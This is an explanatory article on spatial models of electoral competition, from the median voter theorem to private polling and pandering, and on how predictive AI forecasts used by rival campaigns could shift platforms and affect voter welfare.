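# Election platforms when every campaign uses predictive AI

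## How candidates who want votes choose a platform

An election platform is the set of policy positions that a candidate or party commits to before an election. Candidates have always tried to predict how voters would react to their platforms, and have used opinion polls to do so for decades. Many campaigns now also use predictive AI, including models trained on surveys and voter records to estimate how a given person would vote, and language models that answer survey questions in place of real people. Rival campaigns can buy or build the same tools. Economists and political scientists have a theory of which platforms rivals choose when each can forecast the effect on votes, most of which was developed before these tools existed.

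Two candidates are running for one office, and each cares only about winning. Each has a model that takes any pair of platforms and gives the number of votes each candidate would win. The questions are which platforms they will choose and whether voters want those platforms. Predictive AI is a new tool for learning how platforms affect votes. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, began an account of voting from the same need: a government that wants votes has to find out how its actions affect them.

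### Two candidates on a line

*Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929) starts with two shops on a street. Other things equal, customers go to the nearer shop, so each owner gains by moving towards the other, because she keeps the customers at her own end and wins some in the middle. Hotelling saw the same incentive in American politics, where each party "strives to make its platform as much like the other's as possible". The Democrats had once opposed protective tariffs but had moved almost all the way to the Republican position. The move could win them voters between the two positions without losing convinced free-traders, who would still prefer them to the Republicans.

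In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) built a general theory on the assumption that parties "formulate policy strictly as a means of gaining votes". Such parties and candidates are called office-motivated. Policy-motivated candidates also care which policy becomes law.

For example, suppose childcare policy is measured on a scale from 0, meaning no public money, to 10, meaning a great deal of it. Forty percent of voters want 0, 35 percent want 4 and 25 percent want 10, and everyone votes for the nearer candidate. The median voter is the one whose preferred policy has half the electorate on each side. Counting up from 0, the halfway voter is in the group that wants 4, so the median is 4.

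Candidate A starts at 2 and candidate B at 7, and A wins 75 to 25. B then moves to 3, which wins the voters at 4 and at 10, and leads 60 to 40. A moves to 4 and wins those same voters, so A now leads 60 to 40. B can no longer win, because a position just below 4 loses 60 to 40 and one just above it loses 75 to 25. B's best reply is to move to 4 as well and tie, after which neither candidate has a reason to move.

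The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. *Spatial models of political competition under plurality rule* (Osborne, 1995) gives the general proof in a few lines. A candidate can always tie by copying her rival, so neither will accept losing, and any stable outcome is a tie. If the two tie anywhere other than at the median, either can move to the median and win outright, so in a stable outcome both must already be at the median. This is the median voter theorem. Osborne notes that candidates who choose one after another, or whenever they like, still both pick the median.

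*Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium* (Duggan, 2004) reviews proofs that candidates who care about policy rather than office also converge on the median voter's position, as long as they can predict the votes and their own favourite policies lie on opposite sides of that position. They converge because they have to win to enact any policy.

### What the median result takes for granted

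Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, lists fifteen assumptions behind the theorem and argues that if almost any one of them fails, the parties will diverge to some extent. Politicians do differ a good deal in practice. Grofman points out that when a US congressional seat changes party, the old and new members can have very different voting records. The theorem is best treated as a benchmark, and it helps to know which assumptions it depends on.

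The argument that candidates move to the middle requires policy to fit on one line, because with several independent issues there is usually no platform that beats every other. It also requires exactly two candidates, because a third seller on Hotelling's street would set up right beside one of the other two, on the outer side.

The prediction that candidates converge also assumes that everyone votes. Hotelling suspected that the equivalent assumption about shops mattered. If customers buy less from a distant shop, an owner who moves to the centre loses sales to the customers behind her, so she may stop short of her rival. *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model* (Wolf and Meir, 2026) applies this idea to elections. Each voter in the model has a personal cost of voting and turns out only if one candidate is closer than the other by more than that cost. Two candidates with identical platforms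 therefore get no votes, because nobody has a reason to turn out.

Wolf and Meir's candidates settle at 1/4 and 3/4 when voters are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and voting costs are also spread evenly. If the left-hand candidate takes a small step towards the centre, some voters between her and the halfway point start voting because the election now matters more to them, while some voters behind her stop because it matters less. When she starts at 1/4, each group is a quarter of the electorate, so her gains and losses cancel. Only three voters in eight turn out, but the candidates stay apart because of how strongly participation responds to the gap between their platforms, not because of low turnout itself. Wolf and Meir prove that turnout can fall while the candidates move closer together.

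Their result depends on two assumptions. The first is that candidates want as many votes as possible. The more they care instead about their margin over the rival, the closer their platforms become. The second is that voters act as if their own ballot would decide the election. In an older model by John Ledyard, which Wolf and Meir discuss, voters discount the stakes by the small chance that their ballot is decisive, and the candidates converge. Even so, a campaign that forecasts whom people prefer but not whether they will vote leaves out a factor that can greatly change its best platform.

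For platforms to converge, candidates have to know what voters want, and those preferences have to stay fixed. Osborne lists perfect information about preferences among Hotelling's assumptions, and Downs's article takes tastes as fixed. If candidates are uncertain where the median voter stands, their platforms can differ, and Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani show that a small difference then benefits all voters in expectation.

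Finally, the winner has to carry out the platform. *Electoral Competition with Credible Promises and Strategic Voters* (2025) recounts Alberto Alesina's 1988 result that parties in a one-off election do not converge on a platform they would still want to honour after the vote. A party with views of its own can promise the median position and then enact different policies, and voters who look ahead will expect it to. Voters in Downs's article have a partial defence, because they judge a government mainly by its record over the term just ending and use promises to adjust that judgment.

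### When a better platform only raises the chance of a vote

In the childcare example, a candidate can swing 35 percent of the electorate at once with a tiny change in platform. Real voters switch less readily, because some like a candidate's manner or grew up with the party and will forgive a platform slightly worse than the other side's. In models of probabilistic voting, a better platform therefore raises the chance of a person's vote gradually instead of deciding it outright. Hinich (1977) presented an early version in *Equilibrium in spatial voting* and called the median voter result an artifact in the subtitle.

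Lindbeck and Weibull (1987), in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, studied two parties that promise to tax some groups and pay others. Each voter's welfare depends partly on the money, which both parties can calculate, and partly on everything else about the parties, from ideology to personalities, which they can only estimate. Lindbeck and Weibull assume that both parties make the same estimates, which they find natural if the parties have the same information, for example from opinion polls. The assumption would be equally natural if both parties licensed the same AI model.

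The calculation is simplest for a single policy and quadratic losses, meaning that a voter's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the platform and the policy she wants. Let group $g$ make up a share $n_g$ of the electorate and want policy $t_g$. Candidate A proposes $a$ and candidate B proposes $b$. To a member of the group, A's platform is better than B's by

$$(b-t_g)^2-(a-t_g)^2,$$

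and the probability that she votes for A rises with this number. The slope of that rise, $f_g$, is the group's responsiveness: how many of its votes a candidate gains for each unit by which she improves her offer.

At A's best platform, no small step in either direction wins votes on balance. A step towards a group wins more votes if the group is large, if it is responsive, and if it is far away, because with quadratic losses distant voters value a step in their direction most. So A's platform has to satisfy

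$$\sum_g n_g f_g\,(t_g-a)=0.$$

B faces the same equation with $b$ in place of $a$. The weights are the same because a voter on the edge of leaving A is also on the edge of joining B. The two equations have one solution, and both candidates propose it:

$$x^*=\frac{\sum_g n_g f_g t_g}{\sum_g n_g f_g}.$$

This is a weighted average of what the groups want, and it does not depend on the median. If all groups are equally responsive, it is the plain average, a result Duggan calls Hinich's "mean voter" theorem. Banks and Duggan derive that theorem in *Probabilistic Voting in the Spatial Model of Elections* as a special case of a wider result about weighted sums of voters' utilities. Peter Coughlin had reached closely related conclusions about redistribution, and in *Balanced-Budget Redistribution as the Outcome of Political Competition* (1991) he identified the few assumptions that separate the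 two models.

In the childcare electorate, the groups at positions 0, 4 and 10 have shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If the middle group is three times as responsive as the others, the formula gives (0 + 4.2 + 2.5) / 1.7, or about 3.9. If the group at 10 is three times as responsive instead, it gives (0 + 1.4 + 7.5) / 1.5, or about 5.9.

| Responsiveness of the groups at 0, 4 and 10 | Platform of both candidates | Median voter |
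|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3.90 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 1 | 3.94 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 5.93 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 2.17 | 4 |

The median voter is at 4 in every row. (The plain average is also near 4, but only by coincidence.) The candidates all choose the same policy in each row, and in two rows that policy is well away from the median.

A candidate at 5.93 can beat a rival who stays at 4, even though three quarters of the voters are closer to 4, because those voters barely react to the difference. Suppose each unit of responsiveness moves a group's vote by a tenth of a percentage point for each unit of improvement, and each group splits evenly when the platforms are equal. The candidate at 5.93 then loses 1.9 points among the people at 0 and 0.4 points among the people at 4, but gains 5.8 points among the people at 10. Weighting the groups by size gives her 50.6 percent of the vote.

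Duggan reports that as voters' party loyalties shrink towards nothing, candidates stop settling on a single platform and vary it unpredictably, but they nearly always stay close to the median. So whether candidates end up near the median or at the weighted average depends on how much voters care about things other than policy.

In one special case of Lindbeck and Weibull's model, where everyone values money in the same way, groups with weak party ties are the more responsive ones, so both parties favour them. If the poor lean towards one party and the rich towards the other, both parties favour middle earners at the expense of the poor and the rich, and middle earners end up with the highest net incomes. Because the parties make identical promises, each can expect the votes that loyalty alone would have brought it, so shared forecasts change the policy without changing the odds of winning.

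### Where AI enters

Campaigns can estimate every quantity in that formula and alter some of them. AI can change what campaigns know about voters, which messages each voter hears, and what voters want.

Better forecasts can change candidates' platforms even when voters' views stay the same, because they change the campaigns' estimates of how voters will respond. If both candidates believed that all three childcare groups were equally responsive, they would choose a platform of 3.9. If both then learned from a model that the group at 10 was three times as responsive as the others, they would move to 5.9. They would need only knowledge about groups to make this change. In a large electorate, a campaign that knows how loyalties are distributed within a group can already calculate how many votes a small shift in the platform would win, and learning each member's loyalty would not improve that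 calculation.

Knowledge about individual voters becomes valuable once a policy can target them separately. Lindbeck and Weibull describe an extreme case in which voters have no party loyalties, both parties know this, and the government can tax or pay each voter separately. Whatever one party promises, the other can promise to take a little from one person, share it among all the rest, and win every vote but one. The first party can then do the same, so no pair of platforms is stable. Perfect prediction therefore prevents the convergence that was possible with imperfect prediction.

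Knowing about individual voters also helps a campaign decide whom to contact and what to tell them. Microtargeting means sending different messages to different voters using data about them. A campaign can tell each voter about a different part of its platform without changing the platform itself. A group that hears mostly about the proposals it likes should respond more strongly to them, so candidates who foresee this have a reason to shift their platforms towards the groups they can reach. How far they do so in practice is unclear, because researchers have studied platforms mostly with ordinary polls and AI mostly with campaign messages, and findings about messages may not apply to platforms.

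Finally, persuasion changes the policies voters prefer. Suppose the campaigns persuade the middle childcare group to move from 4 to 6, and it remains the most responsive of the three. The median voter moves to 6, and the candidates move from 3.9 to 5.2. The candidates are tracking preferences in the sense that their platforms moved because voters' preferences did, and in the same direction. Someone who saw only that both platforms had risen could not tell whether the campaigns had changed voters' preferences or discovered that the people at 10 were easier to win.

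### Names for the outcomes

*Convergence* means that rival platforms move closer together, wherever they end up. Two candidates who both end up at 5.9 have converged as fully as two who both end up at 4. *Platform polarization* means that rival platforms move further apart.

*Voter polarization* means that voters' own preferences or beliefs move further apart, which can happen even if the platforms don't change. Wolf and Meir make the same distinction between "elite" and "mass" polarization, and in their model mass polarization can cause elite polarization. When voting costs are evenly spread and the electorate is symmetric and not too lumpy, each candidate takes the position that cuts off the outer quarter of the voters on her side. If the voters move further apart, so do the candidates' positions.

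A candidate *panders* when she proposes the policy voters now believe is best despite having information that another would serve them better. This cannot happen under the median voter theorem, which assumes that voters have nothing to learn about policy.

### Which preferences count

Whether a platform follows voters' preferences depends on whether we mean their current preferences or the ones they would have if they were better informed. Suppose most people want to keep the retirement age at 65 because they think the pension fund is sound, but the fund will run out of money in ten years. If they knew that, they would accept 67.

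A platform of 65 follows the voters if it is judged by their present preferences. The median voter theorem and the weighted average both use this standard, since they start from whatever voters want at the time. A better forecast can only help a candidate match those preferences.

A platform of 67 follows voters' informed preferences, meaning the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts. By this standard, a candidate who has read the fund's accounts and still promises 65 is pandering. McMurray's *Polarization and pandering in common interest elections* uses a view of elections that fits this standard and goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem. In this view, voters pool their opinions about what would be best, and a policy wins because the most people judged it right, not because it serves the largest block of interests. The standard is hard to apply because nobody can poll an informed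 electorate, and a politician who claims to speak for one may just be overruling the actual voters.

A campaign might spend a year persuading voters that the country can afford a retirement age of 63, and then promise 63. The platform would fit voters' present preferences but fail a further standard, that the campaign should not have produced those preferences itself. Applied strictly, this standard would also fail a campaign that changed voters' minds by telling them the truth about the pension fund and then proposed 67. It makes more sense as a warning that when a campaign has shaped voters' preferences, their agreement with its platform is not evidence that the candidate responded to them. The standard of informed preferences covers whether the persuasion left voters better or worse informed.

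Downs's article already allowed for this problem, whether or not tastes are fixed. Voters who are unsure which party would serve them can be swayed by facts, and persuaders give them only the facts that help their side. Some of these persuaders also tell the government that the public wants the policy they favor, and one way they do this is by creating that opinion first. Downs argued that a rational government will discount what they say but cannot ignore them, because they may have succeeded in changing public opinion.

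## Two candidates with better forecasts of the median voter

No campaign knows exactly where the median voter stands. Better forecasts, from larger polls or from AI, reduce the error. Whether this brings rival platforms closer to the median and to each other depends on what the candidates want and on whether they have the same forecast. The research on this question was written with opinion polls in mind, but a poll in these models is just a signal about what voters want, so the mathematics applies equally to a forecast from an AI model.

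### Candidates who care about policy

*Candidate Motivation* (Wittman, 1983) models candidates who care about policy as well as winning. If such candidates are unsure where the median voter stands, their platforms stay apart. Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that the platforms differ only slightly when this uncertainty is small.

Suppose the left candidate's favourite policy is at −1 and the right candidate's is at 1. Each candidate's loss is quadratic in the distance between the winning platform and their favourite policy, and neither values office itself. Both have the same forecast, which puts the median voter at 0 but may be wrong by up to $a$ in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. The candidates choose platforms at $-x$ and $x$.

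If the right-hand candidate moves outward by a small distance $d$, she gains something and risks something. She wins about half the time, and when she wins she now enacts a policy closer to her favourite, which is worth $(1-x)d$ to her on average. But the halfway point between the platforms also moves towards her by $d/2$, and there is a probability of $d/4a$ that the median voter is in the strip she has just given up. If so, she gets her rival's policy instead of her own, which costs her $(1+x)^2-(1-x)^2=4x$. The expected cost is therefore $xd/a$, and she stops moving where the gain and the cost are equal:

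$$1-x=\frac{x}{a},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{a}{1+a}.$$

When the forecast can be wrong by as much as 1, the candidates stand at −0.5 and 0.5. When it can be wrong by at most 0.25, they stand at −0.2 and 0.2, and when the limit is 0.1, both are within 0.1 of the centre. They move closer to the centre because, with an accurate forecast, almost any step from the centre towards a favourite policy noticeably lowers a candidate's chance of winning.

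*The Case for Responsible Parties* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2009) gives a general formula that also covers candidates who value office. In the example, both candidates choose platform 0 if office is worth at least $4a$. At $a=1$, office has to be worth as much to a candidate as moving policy from her rival's favourite to her own. At $a=0.25$, a quarter of that is enough. So as forecasts improve and $a$ falls, even candidates who have strong convictions and value office only a little end up with identical platforms.

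Some laboratory evidence supports the mechanism. *Power, ideology, and electoral competition* (Saporiti, 2010) cites experiments by Rebecca Morton in which uncertainty about voters was a major reason ideological candidates took different positions. Her subjects put about 32 percent of the weight on winning and 68 percent on the resulting policy.

Platforms converge less smoothly when one candidate wants office more than the other does. In Saporiti's model, such candidates stand on their own sides of the median if uncertainty is high. With somewhat less uncertainty, both stand on the same side. With less still, no pair of platforms is stable and the candidates choose at random. They both settle at the expected median only when uncertainty is low. Steadily improving forecasts could therefore make platforms less predictable for a while before they converge.

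### Candidates with their own polls

So far both candidates have had the same forecast, but real campaigns keep their polls to themselves. Franklin Roosevelt called private polling his "secret weapon", and Richard Nixon did not share his results even with the Republican National Committee. *Private polling in elections and voter welfare* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2009) models an election in which each candidate sees only her own poll. The candidates care only about winning, so any gap between their platforms comes from what they know, not from their convictions.

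In the model, polls can detect only part of the median voter's position. The rest is a late shift in opinion that polls cannot predict and that happens after the candidates have committed to platforms. In the simplest version, the position before the shift is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. Each poll gives the right answer with some probability, called its *signal precision*, and otherwise gives one of the two wrong answers at random. *Signal correlation* is the probability that the candidates share a single poll result. If they don't, their polls err independently, though two accurate polls will still often agree.

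Suppose precision is 0.7, correlation is zero, and a candidate's poll reads 1. The median voter then has a 70 percent chance of being at 1, a 15 percent chance of being at 0 and a 15 percent chance of being at −1, so the candidate's best estimate is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. One might expect the candidate to choose that position.

But suppose both candidates follow that rule. There is a 53.5 percent chance that the rival's poll also reads 1, in which case they tie at 0.55. Two independent readings of 1 are stronger evidence than one. Both polls read 1 with probability 0.49 if the median voter really is at 1, and with probability 0.0225 if she is at 0 or at −1. The estimate from both readings together is

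$$\frac{0.49-0.0225}{0.49+0.0225+0.0225}\approx 0.87.$$

When the candidates tie at 0.55, both are probably too close to the centre, and either could win more than half the time by standing slightly further out. If the late shift can be anything up to 3 in either direction, a tiny step outward raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent when they tie. If the rival's poll gives a different result, a tiny step hardly changes her chance. Each candidate therefore keeps moving outward until she reaches 0.87, the median that both polls would imply if they agreed.

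In the model, a candidate generally takes the position that would be right if her rival had received the same signal. Bernhardt and colleagues compare this to an auction for something worth the same to everyone, where a bidder bids as if her closest competitor had made the same estimate. The candidate and the bidder both reason from a tie, because that is when a small change in the platform or the bid decides who wins.

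### When candidates stop being predictable

The candidate at 0.87 might also consider moving back towards the centre. This would help her against a rival whose poll result was 0 or −1, and hurt her at the same rate against a rival whose result was also 1. She stays only if her rival's poll is at least as likely to match hers as not. At a precision of 0.7, the chance of a match is 53.5%, which meets this condition. At 0.5, it is only 37.5%, and she would rather move back. With independent polls and three possible results, the arrangement holds only if precision is at least two thirds.

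Below that level, no fixed pair of rules is stable, and candidates choose positions at random within a range. At a precision of 0.5, a candidate whose poll reads 1 estimates the median voter's position at 0.25, while two polls that both read 1 would imply 0.5. She picks a position between 0 and about 0.47, more often near 0.47, and her average position is 0.375. Her position is more moderate than her estimate only about 14 percent of the time.

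Real polls have many more than three possible results, so an exact match is unlikely. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore doubt that candidates whose polls show a large swing will still choose predictable platforms. Such a candidate knows that her rival's poll probably shows a smaller swing, so she holds back and makes her platform harder to predict. Candidates whose polls show a small swing still go further than their polls suggest.

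Some of this is true well beyond the three-reading example. *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2008) summarises a much more general model that the same three economists developed earlier. In that model, the predictable outcome, if there is one, still follows the rule about matching signals. The survey also reports that a tiny amount of private information can destroy every stable pair of fixed platforms, but the median voter theorem still holds approximately because the random platforms that replace them stay close to the median.

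The result that candidates exaggerate their polls depends more on what information each side has. Chan (2001), in *Electoral Competition With Private Information*, used a related model where voters also care about the candidates' personal qualities, and found that platforms could be more extreme or more moderate than the candidates' own estimates of the median voter's position. A candidate with an unusual poll result expects her rival to be nearer to where the median voter was thought to be before the polls, so she gains by moving towards him. But she also has to allow for the possibility that her rival has the same result, which gives her a reason to choose a more extreme platform. If the two candidates' poll results are independent, either effect can be larger.

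### More precise forecasts and more similar ones

AI could change both precision and correlation, which have different effects. The table gives the results for a candidate whose poll reads 1 and the average distance between the two candidates over all possible readings.

| Signal precision | Signal correlation | Her own estimate | Her platform | Average gap between candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
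| 0.7 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

When the polls' precision rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and they stay independent, each platform moves further from the old centre because a reading of 1 is now better evidence. But the gap between the two platforms falls by more than half, because accurate polls usually agree.

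Higher correlation almost closes the gap. It also moves the candidate's platform back towards her own estimate, because she learns little from her rival's agreement if he is probably looking at the same reading. With both changes, she takes the same position in the last row as in the first, but the average gap falls from 0.54 to 0.04, so someone who saw only her platform couldn't tell that the two candidates now offer voters nearly the same thing.

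Precision and correlation have these effects only over part of their range. If polls are useless, candidates ignore them and both stand at 0, so platforms separate only when polls have some precision. With independent polls, the gap between platforms reaches about 0.56 at a precision of two thirds and shrinks to zero as polls become perfect. When precision is low enough that candidates choose platforms at random, a little correlation makes them more extreme. At a precision of 0.5, the average platform after a reading of 1 rises from 0.375 to 0.40 as correlation goes from 0 to 0.2, then falls to 0.27 at a correlation of 0.8.

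Bernhardt and colleagues note that polling has improved while American platforms have polarized, and regard this as consistent with their result on precision. The evidence seems to fit their model less well than they suggest. The model predicts that candidates will move further from the old centre, but not necessarily further from each other, and once polls are fairly good it predicts that they will move closer together. It also makes each candidate equally likely to end up on the left or the right, whereas Republicans are reliably to the right of Democrats. *The Case for Responsible Parties* suggests, more plausibly, that platforms have polarized because the parties' own ideologies have become more extreme. It adds that longer campaigns may have offset some of the gain from better polling by giving opinion more time to change.

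### Why voters may want worse polls

Even if voters want the policy of the median voter, they can gain from candidates who miss it, because voters choose between the candidates after opinion has moved. Suppose the median voter is at 0 when candidates commit to their platforms, and an event before election day will move every voter by one unit, left or right with equal probability. If both candidates stand at 0, the median voter is certain to get a policy one unit from the one she wants. If they stand at −1 and 1, she gets exactly what she wants, because she can elect the candidate whose platform matches her new position.

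Other voters gain too, such as one who always wants a policy one unit to the right of the median. With both candidates at 0, the policy is either exactly what she wants or two units away, and her average squared loss is 2. With candidates at −1 and 1, the policy is always one unit away, and her loss is 1. Her average distance from the policy is the same in both cases, but in the second she is never two units away.

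No candidate has a reason to provide this insurance for its own sake, because she cares about being closer to the median than her rival, not about how close the winner is. In the private polling model, the candidates therefore stand too close together. If precision is 0.7, polls are independent and the late shift can be up to 3 either way, candidates whose polls read 1 stand at 0.87. Voters would do best if those candidates stood at about 1.32, which is further out than any possible poll reading. Bernhardt and colleagues prove that candidates are too moderate whenever polls have three possible readings, and extend the result to more readings under extra conditions.

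Candidates with convictions of their own can choose platforms that are too close together or too far apart for voters. In the Wittman and Calvert example, voters would like the platforms to be at $-a/2$ and $a/2$. At $a=1$, the candidates choose those positions. At $a=0.25$, voters would like each platform to be 0.125 from the centre, but the candidates stand 0.2 from it. Voters still prefer this to two identical platforms. As forecasts improve, the separation voters want shrinks faster than the separation candidates choose.

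The next table shows how the precision and correlation of the candidates' private polls affect the median voter. Each number is her average loss, measured as the squared distance between the winning platform and the policy she wants on election day. The late shift is again up to 3 either way.

| Signal correlation | Precision 0.7 | Precision 0.9 | Perfect polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.66 | 2.81 | 3.00 |
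| 0.8 | 3.35 | 3.12 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 3.47 | 3.19 | 3.00 |

Correlation between the candidates' signals hurts the median voter at both levels of imperfect precision, because it makes the candidates more likely to offer the same policy and makes each of them more moderate. Bernhardt and colleagues prove this for cases where candidates follow the rule about matching signals.

More precise polls bring each candidate closer to the median voter's current position, but they also make the two candidates more alike. When polls are independent and already accurate, the loss of choice outweighs the benefit of closer platforms, and the median voter does best at a precision a little above 0.7. When polls are strongly correlated, the candidates already offer little choice, and raising precision from 0.7 to 0.9 helps her. Bernhardt and colleagues also find, in a version of the model with two possible poll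 readings, that the best level of precision rises with correlation.

They draw two policy conclusions. Campaign spending limits could help voters by reducing what candidates spend on polls, even if campaign advertising is truthful and useful. Bans on public polls could also help by keeping candidates from all learning the same thing. Earlier arguments for such bans relied on how published polls affect voters, such as by causing bandwagons or changing turnout, but this one would apply even if no voter read the polls.

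Their argument for spending limits would be weaker if AI made forecasts cheap. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a finding that 46 percent of spending in US congressional campaigns in 1990 and 1992 went to consultants, mainly pollsters. A limit on total spending could plausibly have reduced polling then. If a campaign can get a good forecast cheaply, the same limit would mostly reduce other spending. Bernhardt told Bleill (2008), in *Polling Places Voters, Candidates At Odds*, that the answer was to limit polling itself, "but unfortunately we can't".

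Voters could also add noise by answering pollsters dishonestly, and they may have selfish reasons to do so. The survey of polling models describes work by Adam Meirowitz in which people know that candidates will use their answers to choose platforms. Someone slightly to the right of centre then gains by claiming to be far to the right, because that pulls the platforms towards her. Complete honesty is almost never stable in his model. Voters would find it harder to distort a forecast in this way if it were built from records of what they do instead of what they say.

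### How much depends on the late shift

The argument for noisy polls depends on opinion shifting unpredictably after candidates choose their platforms. Without that shift, perfect polls would lead both candidates to choose exactly the median voter's election-day position, so adding noise could only hurt her.

The private polling model needs a very large late shift. The shift is assumed to be equally likely to take any value in a range that extends more than twice as far in each direction as the largest position that polls can detect. In the three-reading example, even perfect polls would then remove less than a third of the variance in the median voter's final position. With the range of 3 used in the tables, they would remove about 18 percent. The model would still apply if an AI system measured current opinion perfectly, but not if the system could also predict how opinion would change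 by November.

The size of the shift is a more serious question than the assumption that it is spread evenly over its range. That assumption is mainly a mathematical convenience, which turns complicated curves into straight lines. Bernhardt and colleagues believe their conclusions about where candidates stand would hold without it, and their more general model supports this for the rule about matching signals.

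There is little evidence on how far the median voter's views move between elections. *The Case for Responsible Parties* cites experiments in which 10 to 21 percent of people changed their opinions after discussing an issue with good information. This shows that opinions can move, but most voters never go through anything like it, and changes in opposite directions would leave the median where it was. Surveys from the presidential elections of 1980 to 1996 suggest that the median does not shift much. They asked Americans to place themselves on a seven-point political scale, and the median answer had a standard deviation of only 0.14 points between elections. Bernhardt and colleagues reply that people may be placing themselves relative to everyone else, in which case the whole electorate could move without changing the median answer. That is possible, but then the surveys cannot show that the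 electorate did move either.

Saporiti shows that the effect of convergence on voters' welfare depends on the source of the uncertainty. In his main model, voters' preferences never change, but candidates misjudge how many votes a platform will win. The candidates' chances of winning have the same mathematical form as in a model where voters' preferences shift late, so the candidates choose the same platforms as in that model. But the welfare result reverses. At least a majority of voters prefer the candidates to converge, and all voters do if the candidates are equally motivated by office.

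His version is favourable to convergence in one respect, because the candidates' errors are centred on the truth and so they converge exactly on the real median. If both relied on a poll that placed the median too far to the right, they would converge on the wrong position, and voters would get some benefit from an alternative even if their preferences had not changed.

Another objection is that voters don't choose on policy alone. *How Does Political Uncertainty Affect the Optimal Degree of Policy Divergence?* (Aytimur, Boukouras and Suen, 2024) takes the example where opinion moves one unit left or right and adds a late surprise about which candidate is more competent or honest. Having the better candidate instead of the worse one is worth $\kappa$ to a voter, on a scale where a policy one unit from her ideal lowers her utility by 1. If $\kappa$ is small, the median voter picks the candidate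 with the right policy, and platforms at −1 and 1 serve her well. If $\kappa$ is large, she picks the better candidate whatever the policies are, so separate platforms only add the risk that the better candidate has the wrong policy. When $\kappa$ is above 2, voters prefer both candidates to stand at 0.

The same trade-off appears when both surprises follow a normal distribution. Convergence is best when the standard deviation of the surprise about candidates is at least 3.2 times the variance of the shift in policy preferences. Aytimur and colleagues suggest that voters gain more from separate platforms on a new issue where opinion is unsettled, such as regulating big technology companies, and less when the candidates are newcomers. Better forecasts may therefore remove very little choice that voters would have used in elections decided mostly by character.

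### Rivals who buy from the same AI company

If two campaigns buy the same forecast from one AI vendor, their signal correlation is 1. Each knows what forecast the other received, so neither gains by exaggerating or by choosing a platform at random. At a precision of 0.7, both choose a platform of 0.55 when the forecast is 1, and the gap between their platforms is always zero.

Both platforms would then repeat the vendor's mistakes, which occur in three cases out of ten. With separate polls, one candidate would often have been closer to the median voter, who could have elected her. In the table of losses, a single shared forecast leaves the median voter worse off than two independent polls with a precision of 0.7, even if the shared forecast reads current opinion perfectly. That result depends on the large late shift and may not hold for shared forecasts in general. A more cautious conclusion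 is that if campaigns are going to share a forecast, voters should want it to be as accurate as possible, because the benefit of noise came from the two candidates making different mistakes.

Two campaigns that use separate vendors would not necessarily get independent forecasts, because the vendors may train their models on the same surveys and overestimate the same groups. In the election model, it matters whether the forecasts agree, not who sold them. Two campaigns could also buy from one company and get different forecasts because they asked different questions or added their own data.

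A candidate may also be unsure whether her rival has bought the forecast. Chan studies this case using one informative signal that each candidate sees only some of the time. A candidate who sees it moves only part of the way from the old centre towards the position it implies, because her rival may not have seen it and would then have stayed at the old centre. Information therefore affects platforms less when fewer people have it. A new forecasting tool might move platforms only slightly while a few campaigns use it, and more as it becomes standard.

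In the private polling model, better information is always valuable to the candidate who has it, so a campaign that shares a vendor with its rival would gain by paying for an extra poll that the rival cannot see. If both campaigns do this, each still wins half the time, but voters could gain because the extra polls would make the candidates' forecasts differ again.

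## Candidates who know more than voters about policy

In Chan's model and the private polling model, voters know what they want and candidates try to find out. Candidates can also know things that voters don't, especially about what a policy would do. In the earlier pension example, the fund's accounts show that the retirement age has to rise from 65 to 67. Voters haven't seen the accounts, and they think there is a 60 percent chance that 65 is the right age and a 40 percent chance that 67 is. A candidate who has seen the accounts may still have good reason to pander by promising 65, because voters can't check the figures and have to judge her partly by whether she shares their view.

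### An incumbent who wants to look competent

In 2001, Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a model of an incumbent who wants voters to think she is good at judging policy. In an invented example, half of all incumbents are skilled and always know the right retirement age. The others are unskilled, and their evidence is right 70 percent of the time. If all incumbents follow their evidence, skilled ones choose 65 in 60 percent of cases and unskilled ones in 54 percent. The probability that an incumbent is skilled is therefore 53 percent if she chooses 65 and 47 percent if she chooses 67. If the challenger has an even chance of being skilled, voters keep an incumbent who chooses 65 and replace one who chooses 67.

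Voters who learn before the election which age was right will instead keep an incumbent who chose it and remove one who didn't. According to a later paper by Scott Ashworth and Shotts, quoted in Snyder (2011), voters keep an incumbent who made the popular choice "unless he is proved wrong", but keep one who made the unpopular choice only if he is "proved right". When voters are unlikely to find out, the popular policy is safer even for an incumbent who thinks it is wrong, and if she chooses it, voters get the worse policy.

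This kind of pandering stops when voters are likely to see the results before they vote. It also stops when the incumbent is so far ahead of the challenger, or so far behind, that one unpopular choice would not change which of them voters prefer. It is also partly self-limiting, because if unskilled incumbents always chose 65, only skilled ones would choose 67, and voters would start to reward that choice. An incumbent can even have an electoral reason to choose an unpopular policy that is wrong on her own evidence. This might happen if voters will keep her unless they see her fail, and the unpopular policy would take longer to show its effects.

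News coverage usually makes pandering less likely, but Ashworth and Shotts found exceptions. An incumbent who favours a sound but unpopular policy may choose a popular one instead because she fears that commentators will wrongly condemn the sound one. If commentators criticise her only when the evidence against her is overwhelming, she is freer to do what she thinks is right.

Snyder's example of pandering is Earl Warren, the governor of California, who faced a hard fight for re-election in 1950. Warren proposed a law requiring state employees to swear that they were not Communists, seven months after denouncing a similar oath for university staff. Polls showed that a frightened public supported anti-Communist laws. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and probably wouldn't work. The case fits the definition well,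 but one case can't show how often politicians use polls this way.

### An official who wants voters to trust her values

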